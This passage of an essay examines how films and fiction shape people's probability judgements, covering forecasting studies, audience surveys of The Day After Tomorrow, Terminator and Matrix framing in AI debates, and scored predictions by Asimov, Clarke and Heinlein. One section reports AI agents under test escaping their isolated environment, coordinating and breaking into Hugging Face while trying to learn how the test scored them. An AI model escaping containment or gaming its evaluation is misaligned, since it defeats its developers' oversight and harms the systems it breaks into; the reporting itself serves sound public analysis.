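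In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles from their training they had used in a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes, which do contain frequencies, had an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.17 (lower is better). Those based on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to imagining a surprising scenario, averaged 0.40, and those with no box ticked averaged 0.37. The forecasters chose their own principles, so they may have used comparison classes more often where the past was an unusually good guide. Chang and colleagues also warn against concluding that the other principles were useless.

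One question from the first year illustrates how a comparison class accounts for paths that no one imagined. The question was whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The team's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such an event, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. But an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the original estimate included this stabbing without anyone having to imagine it.

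## The Day After Tomorrow and what films do to viewers' estimates

Good-story bias, if it exists, comes mainly from entertainment, but the forecasters in Istanbul read single sentences and Tetlock's experts imagined their own futures. Film audiences are a better group to study. In 2004, researchers in the United States, Britain and Germany questioned people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, Roland Emmerich's disaster film about climate change. In the film, melting ice pours fresh water into the North Atlantic and shuts down the ocean current that warms the surrounding lands. Within days, storms bring a new ice age to the northern hemisphere. A wave floods Manhattan, survivors burn books in the New York Public Library to keep warm, and a climate scientist treks through the snow to rescue his son.

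Like the invasion stories, the plot has a warning and survivors, but nobody stops the ice age. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) compared the film's claims with the science of the time. They considered a shutdown of the current contested but possible, and the new ice age very improbable or simply false. Viewers who came to expect an ice age after seeing the film had therefore moved away from expert opinion.

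### Three audiences

The American study compared people who had seen the film with people who hadn't. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) describes a national survey a week before the film's release and a second four weeks later, which included extra viewers to make the comparison possible. Leiserowitz's later account, *The Day After Tomorrow*, mentions a third survey, four months on, to look for lasting effects.

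The two European teams questioned the same people before and after the film. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues recruited filmgoers in the foyer of a Norwich cinema in June 2004. Of the 404 who filled in the first questionnaire, 301 completed the second on their way out. Reusswig and his colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research did the same in six German cities and matched 1,118 pairs of questionnaires.

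The main results depend on what the researchers asked:

| Country | Question | Non-viewers, or before the film | Viewers, or after the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Concerned about global warming | 72% | 83% |
| United States | More intense weather is likely within 50 years | 72% | More than 80% |
| Britain | Concern about climate change, from 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Britain | Likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime, from 1 to 8 | 5.55 | 5.32 |
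| Germany | Climate change is dangerous for Germany | 67% | 77% |
| Germany | Climate change is "very probable" | 42% | 26% |

People who had seen the film were more concerned about climate change and considered it more dangerous than people who hadn't. But both European audiences thought climate change was less likely after seeing the film than before.

### Concern and good intentions

The rise in concern in Norwich was small. About 26% of the filmgoers became more concerned about climate change, 12% became less concerned, and 61% did not change their answer. The filmgoers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, neither of which features in the plot. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified crops hardly changed. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the film may have caused a general unease, or that people think of environmental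 problems as connected. In either case, a viewer can become more worried about nuclear waste without learning anything about how likely a leak is.

Many viewers also said they intended to act. In Norwich, 44% said they would do more for the climate, another 25% would try small things such as driving less, and fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. American viewers were more likely than other people to say that their next car would be fuel-efficient, according to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*. Because people easily promise such things to an interviewer, Lowe and colleagues held focus groups with 11 of their filmgoers a month later. One man now recycled more, but the group as a whole had lost some of its sense of urgency.

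Neither concern nor willingness to act measures probability. People insure their houses against fire although they think a fire unlikely, because the loss would be so large. The usual way to combine the two is:

expected loss = probability × damage

If a film doubles the damage a viewer imagines and lowers her estimate of the event's probability by a tenth, her expected loss still rises by 80%. She could then sensibly become more concerned and more willing to act while thinking the event less likely.

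The German answers fit this pattern. The share of viewers who thought climate change dangerous for Germany rose by about ten percentage points, perhaps because they had just seen a rich northern country freeze in the film. The share who thought it extremely dangerous for humanity stayed at about 56%, so the film seems to have made the danger feel closer without making it seem worse overall.

### The fall in judged probability

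Reusswig and colleagues expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. They asked how probable a change in the global climate was, deliberately leaving out any date or particular consequence. The most common change was from "very probable" to "rather probable", made by 230 of the 461 people who had chosen "very probable" before the film. Another 17 of the 461 moved further down. In the whole sample, 310 people lowered their answer, 119 raised it and 674 kept it. Some people would change their answers between any two questionnaires, but if they did so at random, roughly as many would raise their answer as lower it.

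The British fall was much smaller, less than a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale. A change that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The question was whether people would experience climate change in their own lifetimes, but the British paper's abstract describes the result as a fall in belief in "the likelihood of extreme events". Someone could become less confident that they will experience climate change while becoming more confident that an ice age is possible.

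The American result went in the opposite direction and is closer to what good-story bias predicts. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, the two events the plot depends on.

These results can all be true. As with the invasion of Poland and the break in relations, the probability of the whole sequence is the chance of climate change multiplied by the chance that it would lead to an ice age. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the film a viewer gives climate change a 90% probability and thinks there is a 1% chance that it would lead to an ice age. Her probability for the whole sequence is 0.9%. After the film, she lowers the probability of climate change to 80% but raises the chance that it would lead to an ice age to 4%, so her probability for the whole sequence rises to 3.2%. She would seem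 less convinced of climate change in a German questionnaire and more convinced of the plot in an American one.

Nobody knows whether real viewers did this. The German team asked only about the first factor. The American question was whether warming "could" have these effects, and a person may answer yes whether they think the chance is 1% or 40%. The Norwich team asked how likely the sudden change in the film was, and the average answer was 4.34 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"), close to the middle. That seems far too high for an event that Reusswig and colleagues thought very improbable at best. But the question was only on the second questionnaire, so the viewers may have overestimated the event just as much before they saw the film.

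### What viewers thought the question meant

Reusswig and colleagues think the film surprised its audience. Viewers had pictured climate change as slow warming, melting ice caps and damage far away, but the film showed them a sudden freeze in New York. When they were then asked about "climate change" in the questionnaire, their doubts about the freeze may have made them doubt the whole subject. The researchers call this explanation highly speculative.

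If this explanation is right, some of the fall in viewers' estimates may not reflect a change of mind. A viewer who was thinking of slow warming before the film and an ice age after it was answering two different questions. She could have believed throughout that slow warming was certain and an ice age unlikely.

Other viewers may have dismissed the film and climate change together. Among the Germans who called the film pure fiction, about a third thought afterwards that climate change was improbable, compared with 9% of those who thought the film showed what science had found. But people who already doubted climate change would also have been more likely to call the film fiction. Nearly 80% of the audience chose the middle answer, that the film exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, so outright dismissal cannot explain most of the fall.

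The Norwich focus groups complained that they couldn't tell which parts of the film were science and which were fiction. One man said he would have found it more powerful if he had known how likely its events were. Another said that the world can't freeze in a day. Several people thought they would have taken a BBC production on the subject more seriously.

### Who goes to see a climate film

Leiserowitz concludes that films can change many people's beliefs, and says the differences between viewers and non-viewers remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors. But people who already worried about the climate may have been keener to see this film.

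A modest tendency for people who were already concerned to see the film would be enough to produce the American gap in concern. About 10% of Americans saw it. If 11% of those who were already concerned saw it, and 6% of everyone else, then about 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers would be concerned even if the film changed nobody's mind. Controlling for age, education and party removes part of this problem, but it can't remove differences in interest between people who match on all three.

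The survey taken before the release doesn't settle the matter either. If the film raised concern by 11 points among the 10% who saw it, concern in the whole country would rise by about one point. That is too small a change for a poll of 1,000 people to detect reliably, because its margin of error is about three points.

Questioning the same people twice avoids comparing viewers with non-viewers, but the result applies only to people who choose to see such a film. In Norwich, 74% came because they had liked the trailer and 5% because they were interested in climate or environmental films. In Germany, 36% gave the climate as a reason. The German viewers knew that a climate research institute was asking, while the Norwich team mentioned only its university to avoid suggesting answers. Neither team had a control group, although the German team had wanted one before it ran out of time and money.

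Publicity also complicates the American comparison. In a later study described in Leiserowitz's account, Hart and Leiserowitz counted visits to six websites about global warming and found that interest was raised from ten days before the release until 19 days after it. The film had not yet opened during those first ten days, so people who looked things up then were responding to trailers, news reports and arguments about it. A viewer who talked about the Gulf Stream in June might have learned about it from a newspaper. The European before-and-after surveys are less affected by this problem, because viewers had little chance to see news coverage during a two-hour film. But their first questionnaire came after weeks of publicity, so the surveys may have missed any effect the publicity had already had.

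*The Day After*, the 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, came closer to testing a film's effect on a whole country. About 100 million Americans, more than four in ten, watched it on a single evening. If it had moved its viewers by 11 points, national opinion should have shifted by nearly five, which a large poll could detect. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found that opinions had hardly changed. But Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for almost 40 years, so they had much less to learn from a film than the Germans who had never heard of the ocean current. Some may also have changed their minds before the first poll, during the weeks of argument that preceded the broadcast.

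### Stories in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid the problem of people choosing their own stories by assigning what they read. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which students read a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a young girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Whether the story was presented as fact or fiction made no detectable difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed readers were and did not control it. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping.

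Markus Appel and Tobias Richter ran a cleaner comparison in 2007. They gave 81 people either a story that contained true and false statements about the real world or an unrelated control story. Those who read the false statements were more inclined to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group tested two weeks later than in a group tested immediately. One explanation is that people remember a statement longer than they remember that it came from a story.

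This may not conflict with the Norwich focus groups, in which the film's effect had faded after a month, because what faded there was mainly the urge to do something, while Appel and Richter measured belief in statements. The German team asked about probability again about four weeks after the film, when they interviewed 149 people by telephone and could match 101 of them to their earlier questionnaires. These 101 people's estimates had moved back towards their original level but were still below it. Only volunteers who had left a telephone number could be interviewed, so the follow-up is weak evidence about the rest of the audience.

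The effects of stories are usually modest. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. The average correlation between receiving the story and holding the beliefs it favoured was about 0.17. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had received the story would hold the belief more strongly about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Some of the stories were nonfiction, and few of the beliefs were estimates of how likely a future event was.

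The laboratory results do help explain what people learned from *The Day After Tomorrow*. Readers easily absorb a false statement in a story because they are paying attention to the plot. The film's explanation of its disaster is such a statement, and viewers remembered it. In Norwich, 83% of viewers correctly named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the sudden change. When the German team asked viewers for examples of what they had learned, 19% of the answers concerned ocean circulation and 15% concerned the cold or a new ice age.

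An explanation could well make the ice age seem more likely, as the invasion of Poland made a break in diplomatic relations seem more likely to the forecasters in Istanbul. Viewers who had never heard of the current would have had no reason to expect global warming to cause cold until they saw the film. That reason was partly sound, since scientists did take a shutdown of the current seriously. Viewers might therefore have been right to raise their estimates for the shutdown, but they would have been wrong to raise them for the ice age.

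### Available but not believed

In his 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests how a film could influence people who know it is fiction. He writes that the film is "not believed, but it is available". Viewers of the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when the subject comes up, they mention the war as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth, and ask whether history will repeat itself.

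The shelters rule out only a strong belief that nuclear war would come that day. If the films had raised someone's estimate of the probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase, she would still have gone to work. People can misjudge small probabilities by large factors without behaving differently, and Bostrom was worried about errors of this kind.

The best support for the idea in the audience studies comes from a German study that asked people to tick the most dangerous consequences of climate change on a list, with more than one choice allowed. After the film, the share who ticked waves of cold rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share who ticked rising sea levels rose by 11. Fewer people ticked heat, drought, food shortages or the loss of species, none of which appears in the film. Fewer also ticked flooding and environmental refugees, although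 the film shows both. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers may have counted the wave over Manhattan as sea level rise, and that Americans fleeing to Mexico probably seemed unreal. Still, the cold, which drives the plot, gained far more than any other danger, even though the audience had become less sure about climate change in general.

But these people had left the film minutes earlier, and they ticked dangers rather than estimating how likely each one was. The focus groups offer a small test of what comes to mind later. Lowe and colleagues asked the 11 participants which words and images they associated with the film, and then asked the same about climate change. For the film, people mentioned New York under snow, tornadoes and survival. For climate change, they mentioned droughts, rising seas, melting ice caps and effects on poor countries. The two lists were largely separate,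 even though the first question had just reminded participants of the film.

One of them fit Yudkowsky's description better. For about a month after watching *28 Days Later*, a horror film about an infection that destroys Britain, he had wondered how he would protect his family if the whole country turned into zombies. He had in effect used the film as a scenario, though he didn't say he expected it to happen. He thought *The Day After Tomorrow* had affected him in the same way.

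Specialists can do the same with a film they know to be wrong. Alli, Corry and Ivanovic (2025) write in *From spectacle to disaster scenario* that *The Day After Tomorrow* still serves as a prompt for imagining what a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would do. If so, the film has stayed easy to recall for two decades. This may be harmless for people who have a separate estimate of how likely a collapse is, but people without one can judge the likelihood only by how easily the frozen city comes to mind.

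Yudkowsky's suggestion therefore fits the evidence better than the idea that viewers believe what they see. It is also harder to refute, because a film that comes to mind could raise an estimate, leave it unchanged or, as in Germany, perhaps lower it by being hard to believe. A real historical case would normally make people think a similar event more likely, so if the German viewers treated the film as history, it is odd that so many became less certain of climate change.

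There is fairly good evidence that stories can change what people believe about the world, and that this film changed which dangers its viewers thought of. The evidence that films raise the probability people give to the events they depict is much weaker. The American comparison supports that claim but may partly reflect who chose to see the film, and the clearest before-and-after change in probability was a fall, on a question about climate change in general. A direct test would randomly assign people to watch this film or another disaster film of the same length. Before the film, right after it and some months later, they would divide 100% among slow warming, a sudden freeze and no great change.

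## The Terminator and The Matrix in discussions of AI

People discussing advanced AI often begin with a film. Yudkowsky thinks the harm starts there, before anyone has stated a probability, because the film influences which futures they discuss. A researcher who asked viewers to divide 100% among three futures would miss some of this influence, because she would have chosen the futures for them.

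In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills astronauts, or like *A.I.*, in which a robot boy wants his human mother to love him. He compares this to asking whether we should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Anyone who picks one accepts that there are no other options. He says journalists never tell him the future will be like *2001*. By only asking, they say nothing false, which makes it hard to see what needs correcting.

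### Finding the hypothesis

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have defeated humanity and keep people in capsules, wired to a simulated world, while a few free humans fight on from a hidden city called Zion. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put us into capsules a 100-bit proposition. In the game of twenty questions, each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of possibilities, so 20 of them can single out one object among about a million. A 100-bit proposition would take 100 such questions. Its odds start at about 1 to 2^100, where 2^100 is roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, and each bit of evidence doubles them:

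| Bits of evidence in favour | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | Practically zero |
| 90 | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1:4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32:1 | 97% |
| 110 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |

After 98 bits of evidence the proposition is still probably false, but another 12 bits make it almost certainly true. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the hypothesis among the alternatives rather than to confirm it afterwards.

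Someone who opens a discussion with "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips that work. Suppose she starts at even odds because she has no idea, then hears an argument against the capsules that is worth three bits. Her odds fall to 1:8, or about 11%, and she probably feels quite sceptical. If she had started from the proper odds, the same argument would have left her at 1:2^103, so her 11% is too high by a factor of about 10^30.

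The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and the amount of evidence needed depends on how detailed the proposition is. It takes a great deal of evidence to justify believing that "machines will keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world", and far less to justify believing that "some AI system will do serious harm that its makers did not intend", because the second covers so many possible cases. Yudkowsky's calculation is therefore a strong argument against expecting the plot of *The Matrix*, but hardly a reason not to worry about AI. He worries about it himself, and wants people to begin by asking what they know, what they can't predict and which questions matter.

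Wei Dai defends fiction by pointing out that a film can bring up a possibility we had overlooked, and that is still true. But the film doesn't supply the evidence that would normally have led us to consider that possibility, so one as detailed as a film plot should start with a very low probability.

### Who will win, and what nobody asks

According to Yudkowsky, people who start from *The Matrix* think of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle. They ask who will win, who should win, and whether AIs will really be like that. They also treat the subject as entertainment and expect the speaker to offer an amazing vision of the future.

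He lists several things that people leave out of the discussion. One is that "artificial intelligence" covers many possible designs. Asking whether AI will be hostile is a bit like asking whether companies are honest, since the answer depends on the company. Another is that the outcome depends on initial conditions, including how people build the first very capable systems. People also forget to ask how powerful something smarter than us would be, and why its actions would be hard to predict. They also overlook the possibility that some people will take the problem seriously and try to solve it.

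A war between roughly equal sides is only one possibility, and perhaps an unlikely one. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* points out that the machines in *The Matrix* neither help humans live in a utopia nor destroy everyone at once, including the people in Zion. Either outcome would end the plot. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might win almost instantly and without an army. If so, it would be more useful to ask what its designers had made it do than who would win a war.

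Yudkowsky compares Hollywood's influence on discussions of AI to the use of loaded labels in an argument about gun control. A gun lobbyist would object to being introduced as a "shooting freak", and his opponent would object to "victim disarmament advocate", because both know that a label can decide much of an argument before it begins. Yudkowsky does not claim that screenwriters distort the AI debate on purpose, but he asks why people who discuss AI should let them choose the labels.

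### What the Borg have in common

Films can also supply stereotypes. Yudkowsky's example is the Borg of *Star Trek*. He says viewers generalise from these fictional characters as they would from real zebras, and so come to believe that people with computers in their brains will be cold. He calls this belief a racial stereotype based on "literally zero evidence".

Stripes and speed occur together in zebras because of how the animals evolved, but the Borg have both brain implants and cruelty because the writers needed a villain. Watching more episodes makes the link between implants and cruelty feel stronger, though each episode only repeats the writers' original decision. Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake in a first draft, where he wrote that some people defend their use of *The Matrix* as an "example". He left the word in to show that a film is not an example of anything that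 has happened.

*The Terminator* combines intelligence, self-awareness, hatred of humans and a metal skeleton. Someone who has absorbed this stereotype might assume that any very intelligent machine will hate us, or might make the opposite mistake of concluding that a program with no body and no apparent feelings can't be dangerous.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview said what they thought would happen.

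Many of the students thought first of *The Terminator* when they imagined the bad future. About a third used film titles as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were usually brief and vague, or close to the present, with machines that cook and clean. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it. Some students had never seen the films and knew the plots from jokes and conversations.

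The students expected something much less like a film. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so negative.

This is good support for Yudkowsky's idea that a film can be available without being believed, but weaker support for the idea that films limit what people can imagine. The interviewers asked for a disaster, and a student may have named a famous film because it was the quickest way to describe one. The interviews also had no comparison group of students who had grown up without such films. The students interviewed in 2024–25, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar programs, relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation and jobs,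 so films may influence people most when they have no better source of information.

An older dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, led to a more direct test. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. Paul Scharre, whose book on the weapons ICDS (2018) quotes, wondered whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

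The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and summarised the results for Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Half the sample gave their opinion of the weapons first and then said which science fiction films and shows they had seen. The other half answered in the reverse order, which made no detectable difference overall. In earlier polling by Carpenter, the phrase did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons, though it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign.

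People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. The link with viewing may arise because the kind of person who likes these films also tends to oppose such weapons. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the keenest viewers, and a difference in one subgroup can easily be due to chance. Science fiction is also not always associated with fear. A 2022 study by Brewer and colleagues linked it to support for AI.

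None of this research measured how a film changes the probability people give to an AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured the effect of argument, at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. People who attend such an event may be unusually interested in AI risk, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

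We would expect a starting figure of 50% from people who treat the matter as a yes-or-no question and have no idea of the answer, although some of the audience may have had better reasons for choosing it.

### President Biden and the Entity

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

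Reed's remark suggests that Biden was concerned before he saw the film, and the rest of the report supports this. In June, a month before the film opened, Biden discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed it at two meetings. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that a program could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Concern about such fakes led him to prioritize labelling AI-made content, which would not have prevented the loss of the submarine in the film.

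As people repeated the anecdote, they credited the film with more influence. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* later described Biden as "becoming convinced AI is a major risk" after watching the film. A film makes a more appealing explanation for a president's change of mind than months of meetings. The film may still have added to his concern, but we can't tell how much from Reed's comment.

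### Dismissing a risk as science fiction

People can also use films to dismiss a danger. In a 2026 opinion piece for Fortune, a writer who had spent over a decade warning about AI recalls that "the standard response was: science fiction". Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

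Dismissing the danger of AI because it resembles *The Terminator* is the same mistake as believing in it because of the film. Studios would have made films about robot rebellions whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, because rebellions make good plots. The film's existence therefore leaves the odds of a real danger about the same. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely before hearing of the film should still think so afterwards.

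Green's remark could be a fair objection to some people's reasons. If a man's estimate rose from 1% to 10% only because he saw *The Terminator*, he should go back to 1%, but not to zero. A woman who arrived at 10% by studying how engineers train AI systems has no reason to change her estimate.

False warnings may resemble films more often than true ones do, because people who make up predictions like drama. That would justify only a limited discount. If false warnings were twice as likely as true ones to resemble a film, the resemblance should lower an estimate of 10% to about 5%. Calling a risk science fiction usually ends the discussion, which amounts to giving the risk a probability of zero. No later evidence could raise that estimate, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

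The films also give critics an easy target. A critic can refute *The Terminator* by saying that nobody expects a robot to arrive from the future, without considering whether a company could lose control of a system it had built. That general danger can be far more probable than the film's plot. Yudkowsky remarks that anybody who wanted to corrupt the debate would do well to make everyone begin by refuting *Terminator*. People who warn about AI sometimes invite the comparison themselves. The Fortune writer who complained about the standard response goes on to warn of a "Terminator-style scenario".

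Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. They also worry that students who place such dangers a century or more away will see little reason to act now. Both suggestions are plausible, but the interviews did not test them. An experimenter could test the first by describing the same risk to two groups, mentioning *The Terminator* to only one, and asking both how likely the risk is.

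### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for the event. As in the films, machines got out of their makers' control and worked together. PBS reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in a week and about 700 were involved in the attack. But Skynet attacks humanity to preserve itself, whereas the research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that these agents mainly sought to understand how the test scored them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents even wrote of "sacrificing"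 themselves for the "swarm".

Some experts thought the comparison with the films misleading. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, says that the agent cheated at a task it had been given and had not gone rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing before METR's report, blamed OpenAI's carelessness and assured his readers that Skynet "isn't about to gain sentience". Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that the test seemed poorly isolated and monitored. These are faults in how people set up the system, one of the subjects that Yudkowsky says get left out when a conversation starts with a film.

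Others found the event alarming even though the agents had no apparent wish to harm anyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is the right word if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story.

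The break-in really happened, so unlike *The Terminator* it is evidence about how AI agents behave. It should raise the estimated chance of a takeover only to the extent that such incidents are more likely in a world where people eventually lose control of AI than in one where they don't. If careless testing would produce break-ins in either world, as Newport's account suggests, the estimate should barely change. It should rise more, and Cotra's alarm is easier to justify, if agents that break rules to learn about their scores are an early form of a problem that gets harder to solve as agents become more capable.

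## The scored predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

One headline about the break-in at Hugging Face, "James Cameron tried to warn us", credited a film-maker with seeing it coming. Science fiction's admirers often defend it by saying that its authors foresaw a great deal, even if they exaggerated. The World Economic Forum's *Here are 15 sci-fi books that actually predicted the future* (2018) includes *Gulliver's Travels*, in which Jonathan Swift gave Mars two moons about 150 years before an astronomer found them.

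Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* describes a more impressive case. In December 1940 Robert Heinlein wrote "Solution Unsatisfactory", in which an American president authorises a secret project to build a nuclear weapon, with help from scientists who have fled Nazi Europe. The project succeeds by 1945. An aircraft drops radioactive dust on Berlin, the war ends, and an arms race begins. Heinlein was wrong about the type of weapon and the city, but right about much else.

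Many science fiction writers don't want credit for predicting the future. Isaac Asimov used to point out that his story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would reach the top of the mountain, was published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing did. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* calls the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the public's most widespread false belief about the genre.

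### The misses nobody lists

A list of hits doesn't show how good a forecaster is, because it leaves out the misses. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that science fiction writers have described 20,000 future inventions and that 1% of these descriptions came true by luck alone. That would produce 200 hits, enough to fill 13 lists of 15 without any foresight. Since someone could compile such lists whether or not the writers had foresight, the lists should hardly change our estimate of the odds that they did.

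In 2022, the engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that almost all of these futurists count only their successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can advertise 20 successes, and almost nobody will look up the other 480.

Correctly predicting an unusual event can even be a sign of poor overall accuracy. Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) describes a study of interest rate and inflation forecasts by the management scholar Jerker Denrell. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six of them, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Ranking the experts by their unusual successes would have put him first, though he is only one case. Someone who keeps predicting extraordinary events will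 be right when one happens and wrong the rest of the time.

Stories also have the advantage that many of their inventions have no deadline, so a reader can count one as a hit whenever it comes true but never has to count it as a miss. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* mentions a time machine, an invisible man and a Martian invasion as visions that haven't "(yet)" come true.

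### What Arb Research counted

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study that counted failed predictions as well as successful ones. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Tyler Cowen, the economist who defended novels as models, had asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future and warned against selecting only those famous for getting some big things right.

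Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) explains how he tried to meet this condition. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it online, and found Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. This is much fairer than picking writers for their hits, but it may not remove the problem completely, since readers may have kept admiring these three partly because their imagined futures aged better than those of forgotten writers.

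Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research scored the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein in about eight weeks, and Leech (2022) reported the results in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. The team collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They found predictions by searching for text patterns and by reading, and dropped any unrelated to technology. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they had the same time horizon as the average of that author's dated predictions.

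Hired contractors helped to score each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The scorers also rated its difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what people thought at the time:

1. It was already generally known.
2. It was the consensus of experts.
3. It was speculative but followed a trend.
4. It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

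Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses:

| Author | All predictions | About what technology could do | Difficulty 4 or 5 | Difficulty 4 or 5, about technology, with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
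| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. That year Clarke predicted that satellites would let us contact friends without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb scored both predictions as right. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. And in 1949 Clarke predicted robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, but by then the United States had landed two probes there, and neither could move.

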